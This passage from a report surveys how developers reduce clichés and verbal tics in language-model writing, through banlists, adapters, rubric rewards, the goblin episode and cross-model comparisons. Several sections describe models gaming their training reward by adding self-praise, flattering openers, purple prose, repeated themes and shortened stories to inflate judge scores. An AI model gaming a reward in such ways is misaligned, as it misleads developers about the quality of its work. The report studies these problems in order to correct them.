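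Liquid AI found that after FTPO suppresses some tokens, others can cause the same problem. Paech used the method to stop small reasoning models from getting stuck in loops, such as repeating "Wait, let me reconsider" until they ran out of space. In an early version of one model, the share of responses that got stuck fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent, but other tokens sometimes started new loops after the first round of training. Another round on those loops reduced the rate further, though training for too long often created more loops.

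Loops are much easier to detect than clichés, because a program only has to find a passage that repeats at least four times. A new cliché might appear once per story and become noticeable only after hundreds of stories. Still, the result suggests that developers should rebuild a banlist after training, even if they give the model several alternatives. For character names, the evidence so far suggests that new overused names do replace the old ones, but the problem is smaller than the original. Nobody seems to have counted replacement phrases or sentence patterns in the same way after FTPO.

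### Boggia's experiments in Italian

A phrase list works poorly against a construction such as "not X, but Y" because the construction can contain almost any words. Boggia tried three ways to reduce its use in Italian: an instruction in the prompt, preference training, and training on examples of plain writing.

For the first test, three sizes of Claude wrote 72 texts. Half of the prompts included an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid denying one thing in order to assert something grander. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

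| Genre | No instruction | With instruction | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional writing | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The result for argument is fairly strong, even with only 12 texts for each condition, but the drop in promotional writing could easily be due to chance. As Boggia notes, the instruction brought the models' average rate back to roughly the human rate, about 14 for oratory and 12 for argument. The two larger models stopped using the construction altogether, while the smallest used it about half as often as before. If all three wrote about the same amount, the smallest model's rate was still around 33 in oratory and 52 in argument.

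Boggia then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs of texts, each with an emphatic version and a plain one. The model learned to distinguish the preferred version, but its own use of the construction rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. In the second attempt, Boggia trained the model to imitate the plain versions, using 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7.

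The second attempt also used more examples, filtered them more carefully and gave the model more capacity to change, so we can't conclude that imitation works and DPO doesn't. But imitation has an obvious advantage here, because each example shows the model how to express a whole thought plainly. A preference pair only teaches the model to favour one version over another, and it can learn this without becoming much more likely to write the plain version.

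In both attempts, Boggia left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user can attach or remove. For each weight matrix $W$ that it changes, the adapter adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

The scaling factor $\gamma$ controls how strongly the adapter acts. At 0 the model behaves as it did before training, and at 1 the adapter has its full effect. Boggia tried five settings, with 12 texts per genre at each. The figures are again uses per 10,000 words.

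| Scaling factor | Oratory | Argument | Promotional writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

In argument, a factor of 0.75 gave a rate of 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. In oratory, the construction disappeared at 0.5, and Boggia estimates that about 0.4 would match human speeches. In promotional writing, a factor of 0.25 increased the rate from 68.5 to 96.0, although with so few texts this may be chance. The results show that a user can choose after training how far to reduce a tic, but one setting won't suit every genre. A user would also need to confirm the match at 0.75 with new texts, because it was the best of several settings in a small test.

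Boggia also tried two methods that need no training. Generating six texts and keeping the one with the fewest examples cut the rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Asking the model to rewrite its draft affirmatively cut the rate to zero. This is below the human rate, as was the rate with the adapter at full strength.

### Calibration instead of elimination

Boggia argues that developers should aim for calibration, meaning that a model uses a construction about as often as people do in the same genre. Correcting a claim may make an argument clearer or more honest. An emphatic contrast can suit a speech but irritate readers of a hospital discharge summary. A model that never used the construction would lose its legitimate uses, and its writing would differ from people's in a new way.

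This is a good argument against aiming for zero, and it applies to most items on a banlist. People sometimes whisper, and banning "whispered" makes that harder to describe. FTPO leaves some room for such cases because it makes banned wording less likely without prohibiting it. But Paech and colleagues choose their settings to suppress banned wording heavily with little loss of quality, and they don't use the human rate to decide when to stop training.

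A model calibrated to the human rate could match it exactly and still put every contrast in the wrong place. Boggia therefore recommends checking whether the text keeps its meaning and asking people whether each use is appropriate, but reports neither check for the adapter. The human rates are also uncertain. The rate for argument comes from a single author, Cesare Beccaria, an eighteenth-century writer on criminal justice.

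The Italian detector that Boggia validated also complicates the comparison, because it was far less precise on human text than on model text. A model whose measured rate equals Beccaria's could still be using the construction about five times as often as he does, though the true gap is probably smaller, since the detector was more precise on philosophical prose.

A developer could also try to match human writing as a whole, without a list. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026) describes a method that compares a model's whole range of outputs with its training texts. Three sentences in a row began with the same word in 17.4 percent of the human texts, compared with 53.3 percent of texts from a model trained to imitate them in the ordinary way, at a typical sampling temperature, and 18.6 percent of texts from a model trained with the new method. Rosmine sells the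 method and hasn't published how it works, so nobody else can easily check these results.

Rosmine's figures also show how much a banlist can miss. The ordinary model used "is" 44 percent more often than people did and "was" 49 percent more often. No banlist would include words overused by so little, but these are so common that the excess affects almost every paragraph. A model that matches human writing on some measures can still differ on others. With the new method, 8.1 percent of the model's texts contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1 percent of the human texts.

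## Developers' reports on style criteria in reward training

When a developer trains a chatbot for release, style may take up only a few lines of a rubric that also covers accuracy, helpfulness and length. A model trained on a rubric learns to write more of whatever scores well.

Developers can see things outsiders can't, such as the reward each response earned and the examples a model learned from. Their reports are therefore the best source on where a verbal tic came from. The reports are weaker evidence that a style rule works, because developers tend to change many parts of training at once, seldom repeat the training with just one rule removed, and choose which results to publish.

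### Rules against flattery

According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had its K2 model compare its own responses in pairs and rank them against several sets of criteria. Two of the criteria are prohibitions. Under one, responses "must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question", such as "Good question!" The other penalizes any sentence that explains why the response is good.

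Neither criterion mentions clichés. Moonshot wrote them to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving its responses. For example, if a judge model gives higher grades to responses that contain self-praise, the model in training will learn to add it.

A month later, a team at Ant Group reported the same two habits in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). They looked through early responses with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a filter for the patterns they found. A response that opens by praising the question, or that praises itself anywhere, scores zero whatever its other merits. They say the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they don't quantify the improvement.

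These rules are much easier to apply than a ban on clichés, since a compliment in the first sentence is easy to find and rarely serves a purpose. But Moonshot warns that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because its judge often penalized disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" along with the self-praise, and another criterion rewarded a single clear answer. Moonshot doesn't measure this possible effect, but the example shows how a rule against one habit can encourage another, which counting compliments wouldn't detect.

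K2 had a win rate of 85 percent on a creative writing test judged by a language model, compared with 68.5 percent for Claude Opus 4. But that result reflects all of K2's training, so we can't tell what the two rules contributed.

### Telling a judge to penalize clichés

Huang and colleagues also wrote a rubric for a style they call "Plain Narrative", which is simple, restrained and full of concrete detail. The judge scores voice, content and language from 1 to 5. According to its instructions, a response "must avoid clichés and generic statements about life, wisdom, or hardship", and any hint of artificiality is a significant failure.

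In the paper's example, someone asks a model trained this way when it has felt most alive, and it describes a solo climb in the Alps. In the answer, which is about 300 words long, the climber's body is "a symphony of ache", each step is "a testament to the fragile, glorious act of living", and the mountain is "not a challenge to conquer, but a companion". Two other sentences also use "not X, but Y" or a close variant. The original model replied that it has no such experiences and offered a few generic suggestions. The new answer is more vivid, but almost any phrase list would flag it, and it is nothing like the restrained prose in the rubric.

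Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between a judge that gives credit for criteria a response doesn't meet and a rubric that omits something important. The climbing story looks like an example of the judge's mistake, because the rubric mentions clichés. It is only one sample, but Huang and colleagues chose it to illustrate the style, so it is probably not unusually bad.

Their final model, trained with thousands of rubrics, improved from 77.8 to 81.9 on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test. But when they trained only on creativity and empathy, scores on two instruction-following tests fell by about six points each. They called this a "seesaw effect" and dealt with it by training the model first to follow instructions and then to write creatively. Training a model to write in a better style might therefore also make it worse at obeying a list of banned phrases.

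Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, relied much more on negative criteria. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write long stories, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each story received a score of

$$s = P - N + B - D$$

where $P$ is up to 100 points for six merits, such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and $N$ is up to 151 points for ten kinds of fault. $B$ and $D$ are a bonus and a penalty of up to 8 points each for anything the rubric doesn't list. One kind of fault is generic language, which covers stock phrases, and another is predictability, which covers formulaic plots. The researchers identified both by comparing models' stories with human ones.

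The developers added a penalty for overwrought language after they noticed that models trained to earn points for the rubric's merits wrote purple prose. The reward seems to have caused this, because the criteria for voice and vivid scenes encouraged rich language and the rubric did not yet penalize an excess of it.

The new penalty didn't solve the problem completely. Two readers who weren't told which model wrote each piece found some of the final model's language heavy, full of jargon or over-insistent. One story about a hacker on a first date, for example, included the line "the firewall between me and social protocol dropped to zero percent". The penalty may still have helped, but Rajendhran and colleagues don't report how the final model compares with the ones they trained before adding it. The readers preferred the final model to the original in 67.5 percent of comparisons, counting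 ties as half, so its writing had improved overall.

Rajendhran and colleagues ran into another problem that the theory predicts. Stories shorter than requested could get inflated scores because the judge had fewer sentences to find faults in. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward for these stories by the square root of the ratio of actual to requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. A story a quarter as long as requested kept half its reward.

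In the final evaluation, the trained model scored 52.1, up from 18.5. The human stories scored 68.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 72.4. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so its scores may have been biased towards its own writing. But the researchers had designed the rubric to distinguish human stories from AI ones, so it is a bad sign for the rubric that a model outscored the human stories.

### Adding penalties during training

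A fixed rubric can penalize only the faults that its writers anticipated or had already seen. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let a language model write new penalties as the training went along. They trained a Qwen model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between stories. Their method works as follows:

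1. Every five training steps, a large model reads 32 recent stories and sees which ones earned more reward than others written for the same prompt.
2. If it finds a bad habit that the reward seems to encourage, and the habit appears under at least two prompts, it can add one penalty to the list.
3. A smaller model checks every new story against the list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match.
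4. A penalty comes off the list when none of the sampled stories triggers it.

When trained without the penalties, the model settled on one theme regardless of the prompt. By the end of training, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". The table compares the runs with and without the penalties on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, late in training |
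|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.2 |
| With added penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.9 |

The model trained without penalties earned more reward, but its stories scored lower on EQ-Bench. The penalties clearly did more than suppress a few words. But EQ-Bench's judge is a language model, so the result doesn't show that people would find stories by the model trained with them more original.

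Most of the 16 penalties for fiction concern problems of plot and structure that a phrase list would miss. They cover stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, villains who change their minds after a short speech, epilogues that repeat the theme, and twists in which a harmful act turns out to have saved many lives.

The large model kept adding penalties until step 180 of 200. Some of the later penalties may be for habits that replaced earlier habits. But the model could add only one penalty at a time and read only 32 stories, so it may also have been slow to notice habits that were there all along.

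Baldo and colleagues examined replacement more closely in a second task, in which the model replied to patients as a counsellor. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. With the method, the share rose just as quickly until a penalty covered that opening, because the method can only correct a habit that has already appeared.

The researchers then tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 examples plus about 15,000 new pairs of replies they had created. In each new pair, the worse reply showed at least one of the bad habits they had found. The counselling model still learned to exploit the reward model. Baldo and colleagues describe the habits it developed this time as mostly different, but several seem very similar to the earlier ones, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient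 a choice of answers. The retraining apparently failed to remove some of the reward model's old preferences, and the counselling model also found new ones to exploit.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had less success with updating the criteria. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded every story, the average grade rose by 39 points out of 100. When a copy of Qwen3-8B did the grading instead, training produced only 8 percent of that improvement. Giving this smaller grader a rubric written by Opus raised the figure to as much as 35 percent, but rewriting the rubric in later rounds added little. Training the smaller grader on Opus's full written critiques raised it to between 80 and 100 percent.

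The timing may explain why Baldo and colleagues got better results. They checked for new habits every five steps. Ye and Benton rewrote the rubric only after the grades from Opus had started to fall, and found such damage difficult to reverse. The two studies also used different models and judges, so this is only a guess.

A better judge didn't prevent repetition either. Ye and Benton continued training with Opus as the judge but had to stop because the model's stories became too similar. A judge that grades each story separately can't detect similarity between stories.

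Developers can also reward originality directly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses 13 criteria for creative writing and introduces one every 100 steps. Originality comes last, at step 1,200, to keep the model's writing from becoming more novel but less coherent. The precaution is sensible, but the paper attributes its gains to introducing the criteria one at a time, not to any particular order.

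### How ChatGPT learned to mention goblins

All these developers wrote style criteria and then watched for side effects, whereas OpenAI noticed a side effect first and traced it back to the criterion that caused it. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those too. Since the release, "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

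GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more. This time OpenAI found that the mentions came mostly in responses to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

Some of this could have come from the personality's instructions, which included "playful use of language", so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher. This comparison is much better evidence of a cause than a count of words in published text, because it uses the scores that shaped the model.

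OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, or why the reward favoured creatures. Mentioning a goblin may be an easy way to make a sentence sound playful.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy personality instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. This is presumably because the model uses the same weights in both cases.

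OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful responses that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then used some of the model's responses as examples for further training, which made it mention goblins even more.

A hypothetical example shows why a habit reinforced by a reward is difficult to undo. Suppose a model mentions goblins in one of every 1,000 responses, and the reward raises that to four. If the next model learns from those responses, it starts at about four before it receives any reward, and the same reward could then raise the rate to about 16. If the developer removes the reward at this point, the rate stops growing, but the next model still learns the habit from the earlier responses.

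OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. We would expect this from the feedback loop, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples, so it is unclear how much they mattered.

### Removing the reward and banning the word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company also added a rule to the model's instructions in Codex. The rule, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant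 to the user's query".

Removing the reward deals with the original cause. Filtering the data breaks the feedback loop but, like a banlist, requires someone to know which words to look for. The rule in Codex is an instruction to avoid the habit and doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the rule for users who want to see the habit.

If OpenAI had banned only the word "goblin", the reward would have continued to favour other playful creatures. The formula for a penalty combined with a second reward predicts that some of these would then have become more common. OpenAI found that the model already overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons alongside goblins, so these weren't replacement tics. Their overuse shows that the reward had encouraged a type of joke, and that a list based on the most obvious word would have been too short.

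A longer list can also flag harmless words. For example, most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found were appropriate, but a filter that removed every mention of a creature would have removed them too. The Codex rule avoids this problem by allowing mentions of creatures when they are relevant, but it relies on the model to determine relevance.

It is less clear how well the repairs worked. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often when OpenAI retired the personality, but that would have happened even if the model's habits hadn't changed, because nobody was using the instructions that brought out the most goblins. OpenAI had not yet reported results for a model trained from the start without the reward and the examples. As for instructions, PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who said the goblins continued after an update meant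 to curb them. A single post is weak evidence, and the earlier experiments suggest capable models usually follow such instructions.

OpenAI may also have been lucky that the tic was so strange, because employees noticed the goblins and reported them. A reward could similarly cause slight overuse of "nuanced" or "tapestry", but that would be much less likely to prompt an investigation.

### From style rules to judgment

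The goblin rule applies to one product, while OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) covers how the company wants its models to behave in general. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. An earlier version of the spec had a section on style, which OpenAI summarized as default guidance on formatting and delivery, with examples including neat bullet points and concise code. In another section, OpenAI asked for a warm and empathetic tone.

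In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, such as honesty and care, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. The company argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

There is a good case for making this change for clichés. A rule can't anticipate every worn-out phrase or easily tell a frog that belongs in a story from a goblin that doesn't, but a model with good judgment could do both.

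But the developer still has to train that judgment, and this can go wrong, as it did with the Nerdy personality. Its instructions called for playful language without defining it or mentioning goblins, and training then rewarded the model for mentioning creatures. With fewer written rules about style, a model's style depends more on what training rewards, which people outside the company usually can't see.

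## Comparisons of successive models and of published text

Outsiders can look for replacement tics by giving successive versions of a model the same tasks. If suppressing old habits mostly produces new ones, later versions should no longer use the well-known expressions but should have new habitual ones.

### Graphite's count of tells

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Graphite, a search marketing company. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on the same topics from nine models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The models summarized the human articles and then rewrote them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

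Druck calls a pattern a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers. A tell can be a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a frame with gaps, such as "less like a … and more like". Claude Opus 5 used that frame about 105 times as often as people did. The study found nearly 13,000 tells, and 65 percent of them were tells for only one family of models. A banlist built from ChatGPT's writing would therefore miss many of Claude's tells.

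The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how a list becomes outdated. Astra uses em dashes 88 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known tells such as "delve" and "landscape" 29 percent less often. A benchmark that counted only these would find fewer tells in Astra's articles than in the human ones. But Astra uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people do, and it has about 3,700 tells altogether, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

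Astra and Sol share only 45 percent of the tells found in either model. If Sol has 3,600 tells, the two models share about 2,270, and about 1,400 of Astra's tells, or nearly two in five, aren't tells in Sol.

Some of this turnover comes from the cutoff. A phrase that rises from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate counts as a new tell, although no reader would notice the change. Graphite has released its articles, so a researcher could estimate this effect by splitting one model's articles in half and checking how many tells the halves share. But the cutoff can't explain the bigger changes. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

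### Claude and GPT moved in opposite directions

Graphite also measures how far a model's writing is from people's overall, which the number of tells doesn't show. This measure, divergence, compares how often two collections of text use each word, and is zero if every word is equally frequent in both. Claude Opus 5 is closer to human writing on this measure than Claude Opus 4, while Astra is further from it than GPT-4.1.

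An October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 and found the same split. The table combines the two rounds, using figures from Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026).

| Model | Tells | Divergence from human articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,666 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,548 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | slightly fewer than Astra | 0.101 |
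| GPT-6 Astra | about 3,700 | 0.109 |

Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, divergence fell by 19 percent, but the number of tells fell by only 4 percent. This can happen if the model still overuses most of the same phrases but less heavily, or if it now uses very common words at a rate closer to that of human writers.

Graphite's chief executive, Ethan Smith, told Franzen that successive models aren't getting steadily better or worse and are "just sort of different". That is a fair description of GPT but seems too pessimistic for Claude. Opus 4 had 3,746 tells and Opus 4.6 had 3,059, a fall of about 18%. The total should not have fallen if an equally strong new habit had replaced every suppressed one.

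The em dash is a poor guide to these differences. Opus 5 used it about as often as people do and Astra used it much less often, yet Opus 5's word choice was considerably closer to people's than Astra's was.

Graphite also used Claude Opus 5 to score articles on 1,000 of the topics for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Human articles scored 6.65 out of 100, Astra's 7.91, Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Opus 5's 16.75. Model judges may favour their own writing, but Opus 5 scored its own articles much worse than the others. Claude's score rose by 19 percent between Opus 4 and Opus 5, even as the number of tells fell, and then dropped with Opus 5.5.

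Graphite has a commercial interest in attention, and a study that finds thousands of tells attracts plenty of it, but the published data makes the counts easy to check. For questions about originality, the more serious limitation is that the study covers only articles, so it can't show whether Elias and his lighthouse keep appearing in stories from one model to the next.

### What replaced the em dash

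Franzen reports that Graphite counted 2.92 em dashes per thousand words in Opus 5's articles and 0.015 in those by Opus 5.5. New training data is unlikely to explain such a drop, because Opus 5 already used em dashes at about the human rate and more human writing would tend to keep it there. Druck told Franzen he suspects that developers test for particular habits and try to remove them. The study has no evidence about how developers trained the models, but Druck is probably right about the em dash.

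The em dash is also a good place to look for a replacement, because a writer who drops it usually has to use another mark instead. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard for chatbots, compared replies by the same two Claude models in August and September 2026. The figures come from a Chinese news report, *AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from the average sentence lengths of 12.14 and 10.03 words.

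| Per 1,000 words | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Sentences | 82 | 100 |

Per thousand words, Opus 5.5 uses about 19 fewer dashes and semicolons and writes about 17 more sentences. The similar numbers suggest that full stops replaced many of the missing marks. The similarity could partly be a coincidence, since dashes often come in pairs and writers normally replace a pair with two commas or brackets.

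Many readers would consider this change an improvement, and Arena counts it as one, but too many short sentences would be a new stylistic tic.

Comparisons between models need to use the same task, because one model's em dash rate can vary widely between tasks. Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per thousand words in Arena's chat replies, about five times the 2.92 it used in Graphite's articles.

Other changes between the two Claude models look less like replacement. Opus 5 uses "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, but a writer wouldn't normally choose between these phrases. "This matters", which Opus 5.5 uses 116 times as often as people do, is a more likely replacement for "is genuinely" because it also adds emphasis. It would count as one only if it became more common as "is genuinely" became rarer.

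### Wikipedia's lists by period

Graphite tested each model on the same topics, whereas Wikipedia's volunteer editors have collected expressions from AI-generated text that people add to the encyclopedia. *Signs of AI writing*, the editors' guide, groups overused words by period and names the ChatGPT model typical of each. The table shows how much the lists have changed.

| Period | Words listed | Also on the previous list | New words include |
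|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 (GPT-4) | 19 | | "delve", "tapestry", "testament" |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 (GPT-4o) | 12 | 7 | "align with", "fostering", "showcasing" |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 (GPT-5) | 4 | 4 | none |
| From mid-2026 (GPT-6) | 13 | 0 | "dependable", "quietly", "steady" |

None of the 19 words on the earliest list is on the latest one. An evaluator who used the GPT-4 list to score a GPT-6 model would find little to penalize, even if the new model had just as many habits.

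However, the lists mostly shrank for about three years before 13 words appeared at once, and one of those, "foster", is a form of a word from the GPT-4o list. The GPT-5 list is also less empty than it looks, because Wikipedia's editors add phrases about media coverage to it, such as "independent coverage". In that period, some of the overuse may have shifted from single words to citing media coverage as proof that a subject is important.

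These lists are much weaker evidence than a controlled count. Editors are more likely to notice expressions they already suspect, and the Wikipedia page warns that the periods have no hard boundaries. Its only source for the GPT-6 entry is an online review of ChatGPT. Graphite also found that Opus 5.5 uses "dependable" and "steady" at 23 and 11 times the human rate, which gives the new list some support. But the page cites Graphite elsewhere, so the two may not be independent.

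The page also warns that a model that overuses a word doesn't necessarily overuse its synonyms. If bans mainly caused models to use the nearest synonym, we would expect later lists to contain more synonyms of the old words. "Multifaceted" could have replaced "intricate", but few of the other new words have such an obvious predecessor.

Wikipedia's editors present the list as observations, not rules for writing. They ask people not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because removing them could just make AI-generated text harder to detect. Deleting "testament" from an article that exaggerates its subject's importance does not correct the exaggeration.

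### The Economist's comparison

In July 2026, The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* compared AI writing with the newspaper's own. Its journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of the newspaper's articles and asked them to write full versions without web access. The resulting collection of human and AI texts contained 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking house style for human style, the journalists also compared the AI texts with articles from three American news organizations and excerpts from popular novels.

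The models no longer wrote "delve" and used "tapestry" less. Instead they overused "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", along with nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion". Only Claude still used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used fewer than the human writers or any other model in the study. These results agree with Graphite's on the main point, that the best-known signs of AI writing had become less common but others remained.

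The Economist also found that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update, which agrees with Graphite's finding for Claude but conflicts with its finding for GPT. Different baselines could explain the conflict, since The Economist's prose is more uniform than a broad sample of web articles. Timing may matter too, because the article appeared about five weeks before Astra.

One of the newspaper's clues, long sentences with few commas, soon became unreliable. By September, Opus 5.5's chat replies averaged 10 words per sentence, and Wikipedia's editors were describing GPT-6 text as having short sentences with more commas and full stops. Chat replies are choppier than articles, so the Opus 5.5 average doesn't strictly contradict the clue. Still, someone who used the clue that autumn could easily have missed text from the newest models.

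### Few matched measurements

Graphite and The Economist are among the few to have tested recent models. Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the latest models. Their 64 sources included 13 research papers, most of them on older models, and 28 posts or personal reviews. The posts and reviews can show what people notice but not how often it happens. One Chinese reviewer, for example, reported that Astra used more precise words and less unnecessary description in fiction when given a set of writing instructions, and that it repeated itself in popular-science writing without them. Since the task and the instructions both changed, we can't tell which made the difference.

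A model can also change without a new name. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and replaced it three days later with a version that repeats itself less when using software tools. Programs that requested the model by name received the new version automatically. Researchers who collected samples throughout that week would have mixed output from two versions without knowing it. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact version and time of each response, as well as the prompt and settings.

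They also recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another. If a researcher picks the phrases with the highest ratios, some will have ranked high partly by luck, and their ratios will fall in any new sample. When the new sample comes from a newer model, this drop can look like progress.

They also propose reporting both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary, which would help distinguish a tic from a frequent but useful expression. Suppose "rather than" appears in 40 percent of an old model's articles and 60 percent of a new one's, while the share with an unnecessary use falls from 30 to 10 percent. A phrase count would suggest a growing tic, even though readers found unnecessary uses in fewer articles. Graphite counts only frequency, so some of Astra's corrective phrases may be useful.

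### The human baseline moves too

Overrepresentation ratios also depend on human usage, which changes over time. Web text is one way to measure this change, though it mixes human and AI writing. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked since the release* sampled 490,000 English-language web pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives six-month averages per 10,000 words. "Negative parallelism" is Pew's name for constructions such as "not X, but Y".

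| Date | AI vocabulary | Negative parallelism | Em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| July 2023 | 21.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| January 2024 | 25.7 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| July 2024 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| January 2025 | 24.8 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| July 2025 | 28.2 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| January 2026 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 11.2 |

AI vocabulary more than doubled and then fell slightly. The fall doesn't necessarily mean there was less AI writing on the web, because Pew's list may have been growing outdated. Its 27 entries include, in one form or another, all 24 words on Wikipedia's lists for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but according to Wikipedia, only four of those 24 were still typical in the GPT-5 period. Em dashes kept increasing while AI vocabulary fell.

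The count depends on several things at once. If $a$ is the share of web text written by models, $m$ is the models' rate for the listed words and $h$ is the human rate, then the rate on the web is

$$f = a\,m + (1 - a)\,h$$

As an invented example, suppose people use the old vocabulary 12 times per 10,000 words. If models write a quarter of the text on the web and use that vocabulary 60 times per 10,000 words, the overall rate is 24. If models write half of the text but use it only 36 times per 10,000 words, the overall rate is still 24. The models have cut their use by 40 percent, but the overall rate stays the same because their share of the text has doubled.

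The human rate may also change. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in conversational podcasts, where speakers are unlikely to be reading a chatbot's text aloud. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, they combined the trends of other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release.

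In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but only 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases were clear.

Wikipedia's editors date the decline of "delve" in AI text to late 2024, with a sharp drop in 2025, and Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for the word than earlier models. In podcasts, its use peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the estimate of its normal level, by 15 percent in science and technology and by 35 percent in a sample covering all subjects. The decline in podcasts began as OpenAI made GPT-4o free and as the word became famous as a sign of AI writing. If people had only been copying the models, its use should have returned to normal. The further fall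 suggests that some speakers began to avoid the word, although the estimate becomes less reliable the longer it runs. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed high.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's preferred word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time.

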